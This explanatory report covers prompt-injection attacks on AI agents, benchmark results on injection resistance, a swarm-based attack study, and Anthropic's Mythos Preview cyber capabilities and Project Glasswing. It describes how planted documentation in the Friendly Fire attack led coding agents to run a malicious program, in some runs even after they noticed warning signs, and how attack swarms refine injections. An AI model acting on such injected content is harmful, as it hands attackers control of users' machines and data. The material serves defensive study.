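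Whether the theft would have succeeded without the AI tool is harder to judge than in Cline's case. Similar attackers have managed without one. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* traces the Bybit theft to the compromised Mac of a developer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. WOO X, another exchange, described a 2025 attack in which a developer opened a malicious project file on 8 July. The attacker was inside the company's cloud systems by the next day, through the developer's own connection, and was studying its deployment systems the day after that. (The developer had opened the file in Cursor, an AI code editor, but the published timeline does not blame the AI.)

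Judging by these cases, skilled thieves with a foothold at Binance would probably have looked for another way to reach the wallet team, and they may well have found one. In June they had already compromised a member of that team without the internal tool. But Binance caught that attempt, and other exchanges' networks are not evidence of how well Binance had protected its own. It is therefore unclear whether the tool saved the attackers a few days or gave them the only route they could find.

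Ordinary controls would have helped in either case. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra recommends limiting what employees can download and run on company laptops, and what permissions they hold. Requiring a second person to approve any new software that could reach the signing service would also have made it harder for the attackers to reach the money with the stolen token, however they had obtained the token.

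### How common these attacks are

Two incidents are too few to show how often attackers hijack company AI tools, and most available counts measure something else. Binance, for example, detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Many involved fake interviews or malicious developer tools, but the figure covers attempts on a single company, and Binance did not present them as attacks on AI.

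Counts of injected text on web pages, or in the traffic of companies that use AI, also measure attempts. A planted instruction does no harm until an agent with enough power to do damage reads and obeys it, so the share of pages containing such text could double without any rise in losses. These counts could also miss serious attacks. If the Binance thieves logged in to the AI tool and asked it for help, a search for injected text would have found nothing.

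*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), by Bruce Schneier and colleagues, divides an attack on an AI system into seven stages, starting when injected text reaches the model and ending when the attacker achieves a goal such as stealing data. In between, the attacker may override the model's safety training, explore the system, arrange to stay in it, control it remotely and spread to other systems. Among 36 papers and real incidents, the study found at least 21 attacks that went through four or more stages.

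If the Cline attack ran as Khan described, it fits this pattern well. The attacker got in through the issue title and planted files that outlasted the bot's short session. The nightly job then carried the attack into a more privileged system, and the stolen token made the unauthorised release possible. This is a reason to judge an agent by everything it is connected to, including systems its own permissions do not cover.

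But 21 out of 36 is not a success rate, because the collection mixes laboratory work with real incidents, and researchers have more reason to write up an elaborate attack than one that failed early. The study shows that attackers can turn injected text into a long intrusion, but it can't show how many companies have suffered one or what it cost them.

Khan's test on a copy of the Cline project was a demonstration, while the strange build failures were signs of a real intrusion that did no known damage at the time. Only the February release reached users, and it left them with unwanted software but no known theft. Binance's loss was very large, but nobody outside the investigation can yet tell how much of it to attribute to the AI tool.

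## Tests of whether AI agents resist injected instructions

Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted program every time in Khan's copy of the Cline project, even though it had outscored its rivals at resisting prompt injection when it came out in November 2025. That earlier result came from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack in that test worked 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Models released since then do much better. Whether the problem will fade depends on how much models improve and whether attackers improve too.

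### One attempt and many attempts

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a chart of results from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Gray Swan developed with AISI. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Gray Swan tried indirect injections in 19 scenarios and estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed within one, 10 and 100 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary, gives the chart's figures as 0.6% within one attempt and 4.8% within 100, but elsewhere gives 0.1% for one attempt.

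The improvement since Opus 4.5 is hard to measure exactly because Anthropic and Gray Swan have corrected grading errors in the benchmark. Comparisons within the card are more reliable. One test used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attack over repeated attempts, against models operating a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt worked 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Mythos Preview. Within 200 attempts, Shade achieved 78.6% of its goals against Opus 4.6 and 21.4% against Mythos Preview. Anthropic's additional safeguards did not change the 21.4% figure. In coding tests with the same reasoning setting, Shade achieved none of its goals against Mythos Preview.

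The difference was even larger in a browser test. Professional red-teamers developed attacks against Opus 4.6 that worked at least once in 80% of 148 environments. The same attacks worked in only one environment against Mythos Preview. Anthropic acknowledges that the test may have missed weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview, since the attacks were developed against the older model.

An attacker who can try many times can have a high chance of eventually succeeding, even if each attempt rarely works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, that chance is about 63% after 1,000 attempts.

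Real attempts are rarely independent, though. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts, based on the 4.7% rate, but Gray Swan measured 63%. For Mythos Preview on computer use, it predicts about 58% within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 21%. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The 200-attempt results for computer use are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that Shade attempted 14 goals and achieved three of them against Mythos Preview. If so, each attempt on those three goals worked about 2% of the time, which would make success within 200 attempts almost certain for each of them.

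Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. A thousand copies of one email, sent to agents that run the same model, are closer to one attempt than to a thousand. Nearly all the copies will probably fail if the model ignores the email, but if it follows the instructions, the attacker may hijack most of the agents at once. An attacker who can see how the model responds can also learn from failures, so later attempts may be better.

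### Results for newer models

Claude Opus 5 did even better on another Gray Swan benchmark, for indirect injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results, in which attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's software.

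OpenAI's own tests give lower rates for its models, but they use different attacks, so the results aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that by October the rates for GPT-6 Sol were 0.01% and 2.87%. OpenAI has nearly eliminated failures on its direct test but has made much less progress on indirect injection, which is the greater danger for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

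Progress is also uneven from one release to the next. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including resistance to prompt injection. Mythos 5 then set a record on a Gray Swan benchmark, but Anthropic placed it between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, is Anthropic's most robust model to date on the indirect-injection benchmark. A company that upgrades its agent's model therefore can't assume that the new one is harder to hijack in the setting where the company uses it.

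### Swarms of attacking agents

Low success rates could mean that models have become safe or that the attackers in the tests are too weak. Weak attackers have been the explanation before. A 2025 study broke through twelve popular defences by letting its attackers adapt, which raised success rates from nearly zero to over 90%. Partly because of that result, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), tests whether a better attacker could still get through to recent Gemini models. Those models fell for fewer than 1% of the attacks that human competitors had found in a Gray Swan contest.

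One test uses 100 scenarios in which an agent working on a user's request receives injected text in a tool's reply. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to enter invented blood-pressure readings in a health tracker. The attack counts as successful only if the agent uses the intended tool with almost exactly the intended values.

Most earlier tests gave the attacker an obviously harmful goal, such as stealing data. A model might refuse such a goal because it recognises the harm, but still obey injected instructions that seem harmless. Kurakin and colleagues chose goals that were unrelated to the user's task but not necessarily harmful, to measure whether models obey injected instructions separately from what they know about security. They also point out that routine administrative tasks can combine into an attack. For example, ransomware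 can work by listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. They started with a library of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. Each agent wrote an injection, tried it on the target model, received a score for how close it had come to working, and revised it. The agents posted notes for one another and could look up the best attempts so far. Each agent had 20 tries per scenario, for a maximum of 320 in total, and the search stopped as soon as one worked.

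With Google's Gemini 4 Argon running the swarm, every target gave way in some scenarios:

| Target model | Scenarios hijacked within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 99% | 99% |

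The open-weight models were very bad at resisting injected instructions, despite high scores on ordinary capability tests. General ability therefore does not by itself make a model resistant, and a company that builds an agent on one of these models needs to rely much more on protection outside the model.

Gemini 4 Argon's results also illustrate the second way independence can fail. At the pace of its first 150 tries, the swarm would have hijacked about 26% of scenarios by the 320th try, but it hijacked 34%. The difference is consistent with attackers learning, though with only 100 scenarios, some of it may be chance.

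Attacks succeeded more often when a stronger model ran the swarm. A swarm run by any of the three Flash models never hijacked Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, but one run by Argon itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios. The weakest attacker hijacked Gemini 3.8 Flash in 24% of scenarios, and the strongest did so in 66%. According to Kurakin and colleagues, Argon's agents converged on promising ideas faster, and Argon was better at making the attacker's action look like a necessary step in the user's task.

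Defence has improved faster than attack across four Gemini models, though unevenly. When each model attacked itself, the attacks succeeded within 150 tries in 83% of scenarios for 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for 4 Argon. Argon is not a Flash model, so its lower rate may partly reflect a difference in size. An agent is in greater danger if its owner keeps the same model while attackers move on to newer ones.

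The researchers suspect that models good at other kinds of hacking are also good at hijacking agents through injection. Argon scored 87.4% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, far above the four other models they compared, and it was by far the best attacker. The pattern is weak among the other four. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%, but each hijacked Argon in only about 3% of scenarios. The evidence for the link therefore comes mainly from Argon.

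These results probably overstate the danger to someone using a finished Google product. The team switched off Google's defences around Gemini, and a model has less reason to refuse a harmless action than a harmful one. In a separate test, the team attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's outside defences on, using mostly familiar, harmful goals. The swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries, and an older public attack tool succeeded in 2. Both the attacker and the number of tries differed from the main experiment, so the difference in results between the two experiments does not measure the effect of the outside defences.

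A real attacker would also rarely get 320 scored tries against a victim's email assistant. But they can practice on their own account or, with an open-weight model, on their own hardware, and send the victim only the attack that worked. The study tested no Claude or GPT models, so it can't show how they would fare.

### When more training attacks produce a weaker defence

Developers often respond to such attacks by running an automated attacker against their model, collecting the injections that work, and training the model to ignore them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a more successful attacker often did not supply better training material.

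The researchers used two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and tested both copies against three kinds of attack that were not in their training. Under the worst of the three, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

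The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated the same few tricks in different words. Once an attack tool succeeds with one trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it gains little by trying others. Both tools include rewards for variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

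The copy trained on more attacks was easier to hijack than the copy trained on fewer, but He and colleagues did not show that training made the model easier to hijack than no training at all. There were only 40 test tasks, and the two copies were hijacked on 19 and 11 of them. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team had picked tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the untrained model. In the three other set-ups, training on the larger collection gave worse results in two, by only one or two tasks, and slightly better results in the third. The collections came from different tools, so differences other than size may explain the results.

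Training also made the models less useful. With no attack present, Qwen3-4B's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 62% to between 49% and 61%, depending on the method and the collection. A second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%. For both models, the training method that gave the lowest hijacking rates also reduced ordinary task completion the most. A model can learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's task unfinished.

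Results for PIPETTE, a method developed by He and colleagues, suggest that training on varied attacks helps. PIPETTE sorts successful injections by the trick they use and rewards the attack tool for finding new tricks. It also changes how the target model learns from the injections. After training, attackers who kept revising their injections still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 tasks, and the trained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original. Training can still make agents safer, but the number of attacks a vendor has trained on is poor evidence that its agents are safer.

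### Friendly Fire

Most agents encounter hostile text only occasionally, but agents that check other people's code for security problems are supposed to look for it. On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects, published Friendly Fire, an attack on these agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

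AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack in which researchers added a malicious program to a copy of an ordinary open-source library, with documentation that presented the program as part of the project's own security checks. They then asked an agent to test the library's security. The agent found the documentation, inspected the program, judged it safe and ran it, which let the researchers run commands on the user's machine. The documentation made the harmful step look like part of the agent's task and contained no open instruction to disobey anyone.

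The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with three models and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf designed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did not have to change it for the other models. In some runs, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed that the planted files did not belong to the original library, or Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models ran the program anyway. Better detection would not have helped in those runs, because the model had already noticed a warning sign.

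The attack worked only if users had switched on an autonomous mode (The Hacker News, 2026). In these modes, a second AI system approves commands it classifies as safe and refers the rest to the user. Both companies offer this as a safer alternative to letting the agent run everything. Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but give no rate, so their results can't be compared with the benchmark figures. Their demonstration also stopped once the planted program had run.

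Other cases make the route more plausible. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, a Mozilla security team, got Claude Code to run an attacker's commands from a project that looked clean. The AI Now brief also says a maintainer of jqwik, a software-testing tool, added an instruction telling coding agents to delete tests and code. Claude Code caught that instruction, but other agents did not. Current models may therefore stop crude injections but miss ones that fit the task.

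Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that companies and governments that add AI to their defences also give attackers another target. An agent looking for weaknesses in unfamiliar code has to read material that an attacker may have written, and it is more useful if it can also run programs. An attacker who expects such a review can write code aimed at the agent. If a company automatically checks every software update this way, the check itself could set off the attack before anyone has decided to install the update.

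That is a good reason to protect security agents themselves. The AI Now Institute goes further and advises organisations not to use agents at all in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. The demonstration doesn't establish this, because it doesn't measure how many serious flaws such agents find, or how often human reviewers infect their own machines by running unfamiliar code, as an engineer at Binance did. The advice also relies on doubts that AI gives attackers much of an advantage, and tests of Mythos Preview's hacking ability have made those doubts harder to sustain. Whether a security agent is worth using despite being an extra target depends on how much it finds and how much an attacker would gain by hijacking it. Defenders can largely control how much an attacker would gain.

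### Defences that do not rely on the model

The most restrictive option for an agent that reviews code is to let it read but not run anything, which is what Cline chose for its future bots. This would have stopped Friendly Fire. But the agent couldn't run the software to confirm a suspected flaw or check that a repair works, so people would have to sort through more false alarms themselves.

Isolation sacrifices less of the agent's usefulness. The agent can run code inside a sandbox, a restricted environment separated from the rest of the computer. If the sandbox contains no passwords and has no connection to the internet or the company's network, a hijacked agent has little to steal and nowhere to send it. But the agent also can't download missing components or test how the code works with other systems, and someone else has to move its repairs into the real project.

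*The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), a post about Codex, argues that the tool's default isolation blocks the attack. The AI Now brief responds to this kind of argument by pointing out that sandboxes have flaws too, and cites two in Claude Code's. Both points can be true. In the Codex mode that Milanov and Khlaaf tested, the second AI system could also approve requests for wider access than the sandbox normally allows, so the protection still depended partly on a model. A sandbox whose limits no model can relax is stronger. An attacker could still find a way to escape it, but needing that second weakness makes the attack considerably harder.

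Requiring a person to approve each command also takes the decision away from the model, but it defeats much of the purpose of automation. Milanov and Khlaaf doubt that it is very safe, because people who see many requests stop reading them carefully, and users without security training may not recognise a bad one. Approval is likely to work better when the system asks rarely, for example only before an agent sends data out or makes a change it cannot undo.

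David C recommends logging what the model reads and writes, and which tools it uses. Attackers usually need several tries, and a run of failed tool requests may reveal them before they succeed. Logging would help against an attacker who experiments on the live system, as the swarm did, but not against one who has already tested the attack elsewhere. David C is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways.

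Milanov and Khlaaf's own rule is much stricter. They would keep an agent away from untrusted material if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems, or if other software or people making security decisions rely on its output. Taken literally, this excludes most of the work that makes agents attractive to companies, including nearly all automated code review. But the last condition covers a risk that permissions and isolation leave open. A hijacked code reviewer can still report that malicious code is safe, even if its sandbox works perfectly, and the attacker gets in if the company installs the code on that advice. To guard against this, a company can have a conventional scanner or a person also check the code before it is installed, though this uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

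## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is the main evidence against the AI Now Institute's doubt that AI gives attackers much of an advantage. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to exploit flaws have held up well. It is less clear how much better the model is at finding flaws, and repairs have lagged far behind discoveries.

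### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, according to the company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Its hacking ability came with general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working alone. When asked, the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look overnight for a way to run code on a remote machine and had a working exploit the next morning.

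One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Carlini and colleagues ran the search about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but the total is a fairer measure of the cost because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

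Mythos Preview was far better at writing exploits than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. Those exploits worked against the engine on its own, and an attacker targeting a real browser would also have to escape its sandbox. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview escaped a browser sandbox in another case by chaining four vulnerabilities.

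Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, and publishing them would have helped attackers, so Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. When it releases a report, anyone can confirm that the text has not changed, but until then outsiders can't tell from the fingerprint whether the flaw is real or serious.

### The design of Glasswing

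Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and thought some of them might not try to prevent misuse. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block dangerous requests, and planned to try new safeguards on a weaker model first.

*Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme Anthropic set up to use that time. Eleven organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their defences with simulated attacks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

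In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many work in sectors the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. The plan gives defenders an advantage only if they fix flaws before other developers build similarly capable models.

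### Attacks on simulated networks

In independent tests by AISI, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so AISI did not take the failure as evidence that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

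AISI then received a newer version of the model, which did much better. It completed the corporate intrusion in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released publicly, completed the corporate intrusion in 3 of 10.

These ranges have no active defenders and give the model network access from the start, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presents a set of open tests from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab. Leading AI systems completed some of its realistic attack tasks and altered their attack code to get past defences on individual machines, which gives some reason to expect that defences will not always stop such models.

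AISI's tests may also understate what a well-funded attacker could do. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens.

AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not say by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Six tasks are also too few to establish a new trend.

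### How large the jump was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, though the size of the jump is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of 1 to 5 months.

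This helps explain why some people saw no difference between the two models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest single-skill tasks and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. But that comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. Several older benchmarks also could not distinguish the models because both scored close to the maximum.

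Much of the seven-month lead comes from four sets of tests. Anthropic built one and ran its own models on two others, including ExploitBench, whose creators checked the results and transcripts. The fourth set is AISI's ranges. The evidence for a jump in the ability to exploit flaws therefore does not depend only on Anthropic's own reports.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, but Glasswing also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Telling these explanations apart would require giving an old and a new model equal budgets on the same code, and Epoch AI found no suitable public benchmark that does this.

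Mozilla's experience with Firefox shows the difficulty. Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs found by Opus 4.6, then 271 found by Mythos Preview, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. A twelvefold increase is hard to explain by spending alone, but neither figure comes with a budget. Opus 4.6 was also already good at finding bugs. It found its 22 in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*.

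Epoch AI thinks the clearest improvement in finding flaws is that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Cloudflare, an internet company and Glasswing partner, noticed the same thing. When a model can write a working demonstration of a flaw, staff don't have to ask whether the flaw is real. This may matter more in practice than the number of flaws found, because people still check most reports by hand.

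### Where the 83% figure comes from

ITPro's *Cybersecurity in the age of Mythos* reports, citing a webinar by the security firm Sophos, that the model succeeds 83% of the time at writing "weaponized exploit code" on its first attempt. That figure is wrong for exploits, but it matches the model's score on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests an easier task.

*CyberGym* (2025) tests AI models on 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the code that contains it. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that the model succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. The crash shows that someone can trigger the flaw. An attacker who wants to steal data or take over the machine must usually also control what the program does next,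 which is much harder.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, give results for two benchmarks that do require the model to run its own code on the target:

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CyberGym | Crash caused by a described flaw | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitBench | Running code in the JavaScript engine used by Chrome | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
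| ExploitGym | Running code through the intended flaw within two hours | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |

Mythos Preview therefore succeeded on 51% of the ExploitBench flaws, with several tries at each, and on 17% of those in ExploitGym. The second figure slightly understates the model's ability, because ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws can give an attacker this much control. Counting only those feasible tasks, the success rate would be about 27%. But the tests also ran with standard security protections switched off, which made the tasks easier than real attacks.

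Mythos Preview writes working exploits less often than the 83% figure suggests, but it improves on its predecessor, Opus 4.6, by more than that figure shows. It beat Opus 4.6 by 16 percentage points on CyberGym, but succeeded about ten times as often on ExploitGym.

### What the sceptics get right

curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is the sceptics' best example on finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model found flaws to a more advanced degree than earlier tools. Epoch AI replies that curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and that several AI scanners had searched it before Mythos Preview did. Few flaws may have remained. That defence still concedes part of the maintainer's point, since it means that earlier tools had already found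 nearly everything. The result says little about software that has had less attention, and nothing about exploiting flaws.

The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unreported one, because a searcher also has to reject a huge amount of harmless code. But small models are cheap, so a defender or an attacker can run many at once. If AISLE is right, attackers could already find some of these flaws without Mythos Preview, and restricting the model protected the public less than Anthropic implied.

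Bruce Schneier suspects that publicity and cost influenced Anthropic's decision. His May essay on Schneier on Security, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, argues that the model was very expensive to run and that Anthropic probably lacked the computing power for a general release. It adds that hinting at frightening abilities without proving them would raise the company's value. Anthropic released a similar model to the public in June, but that does not settle the question, because the company may have added safeguards and computing power by then. Anthropic's motives do not affect what AISI measured.

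Schneier expects AI from several developers to make the near future more dangerous, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, and many systems never get patched. In the long run, he thinks defenders will gain more, because developers will use AI to remove flaws before they release software. Anthropic's forecast is similar. He disagrees with the company mainly over whether Mythos Preview was unusual enough to deserve its treatment.

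In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Elze (2026), who writes for the security firm TrustedSec, makes a more practical objection. Elze accepts that the model is very good at finding bugs and useful for writing exploits, but argues that most organisations lose money to criminals who buy stolen passwords, trick employees or use old flaws, and then move easily through a poorly segmented network. A vulnerability matters to these organisations only if an attacker can reach it and the attack is worth the effort. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official now at the firm Halcyon, likewise said in a Reuters article republished by Insurance Journal that most threats still do not rely on AI at all.

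This is good advice for a typical company deciding what to fix next week. It applies less well to makers of browsers and operating systems, because one flaw in their products can expose an enormous number of people. Elze also thinks Mythos Preview makes old problems worse. A model that quickly turns a published fix into an attack gives companies less time to install the fix, and one that exploits flaws inside a network makes a stolen password more damaging.

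### The repair bottleneck

Anthropic's own search of open-source software produced far more possible flaws than people could check and fix. A public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) tracks them, and The Decoder recorded its counts in May:

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
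| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The Decoder compared the 97 patches with all 23,019 candidates, which makes the repair rate look worse than it was. Nobody had yet checked most of the candidates, and maintainers cannot fix flaws they don't know about. The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from about 6% in May to 12% in November.

That is still very low, and there are delays at several stages. By November, the outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. They had confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the flaws they reviewed to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates or bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but the company says it is also holding back many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. Anthropic's other 3,225 reports went to maintainers without outside review, sometimes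 at the maintainers' request.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Open-source maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic was probably missing some fixes that projects made quietly, and maintainers already had too much work. Some had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

The first reason has since become much weaker. By November, every report in the May count was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from those reports, they would cover only about 40% of them. The share could be higher, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company later found many duplicates among its reports, and it may still be missing unannounced fixes. But the figures suggest that overwork was a large part of the problem from the start.

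Organisations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws. Business customers using Opus 4.7 in a separate Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. These organisations did not have to persuade an outside volunteer to read a report, agree that it mattered and find time for it. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software by late May, but Anthropic gave no total for those fixed.

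The lack of detail made outsiders suspicious. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, found it odd that Anthropic's April research had named only one officially catalogued flaw. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. By November, Anthropic had published details of many flaws, including serious ones in the Linux kernel and in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. These details remove much of the doubt about whether the flaws were real. They don't show that the unreviewed candidates are equally reliable, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first.

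A patch does not end the danger either. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it against anyone who has not installed the update. Faster patching could therefore increase attacks for a while if users are slow to update. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

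Anthropic's early spending went mostly to using the model. It offered 25 times as much in credits as it gave to open-source groups, though partners can also use the credits to write and test fixes. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and repairing them. That change seems right, because more than 30,000 candidate flaws still await review. Paying people to check and fix the worst of these could do a lot for security, while finding another thousand would do little.

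### Mythos-class models after June

On 2 June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity to the weaker Opus 4.8. This avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is telling defenders from attackers when both may ask for the same thing, but honest security workers also lose the stronger model's help.

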